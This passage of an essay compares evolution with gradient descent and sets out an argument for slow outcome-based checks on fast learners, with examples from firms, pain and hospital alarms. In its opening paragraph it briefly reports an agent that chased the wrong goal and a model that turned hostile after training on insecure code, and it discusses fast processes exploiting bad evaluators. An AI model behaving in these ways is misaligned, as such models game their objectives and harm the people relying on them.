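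Some critics would drop the comparison altogether because researchers can now experiment on trained networks. They are right about existing models. The agent that ran past its coin and the model that became hostile after training on insecure code are better evidence about gradient descent than anything in human history. The dispute continues because much of it concerns systems far more capable than any researchers can test today.

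### Slow checks on fast learners

Gwern has also argued for keeping something like natural selection in place around faster learners. His 2018 essay describes two levels. The inner level learns quickly from convenient signals that may mislead it. The outer level is slow and wasteful, but it relies on real outcomes, such as death or bankruptcy, which no argument can change.

One of his examples is the firm. Managers plan with budgets, forecasts and internal targets, and they can act on a mistaken theory for years. Market results rarely show which decision was wrong, but a firm that keeps losing money eventually closes. Pain plays a similar part in the body by forcing people to attend to harm when they would rather do something else. People born unable to feel pain know that burns and broken bones are harmful, yet they injure themselves repeatedly and often die young.

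By this argument, evolution's crude feedback has a use that the gradient example doesn't show. A gradient shows precisely how to reduce an error, but not whether that error was the right thing to measure. A slow test on real outcomes can reveal a bad evaluator that the faster process would exploit indefinitely. The Michigan hospital that switched off its sepsis alarm was applying such a test.

Slow checks need many cases. Suppose a planning method lowers the share of firms that fail each year from 10 to 9 per cent. To detect the difference reliably within one year, an economist would need about 14,000 firms that use the method and as many that don't. The check also enforces only what the outcome measures, so a firm that stays solvent by cheating its customers would pass.

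Above all, some alternatives have to survive when others fail. A market can lose a firm because others remain, but Schneider's Meadow had only one population of butterflies. If every hospital runs the same alarm, no ward has a different one that might have done better.
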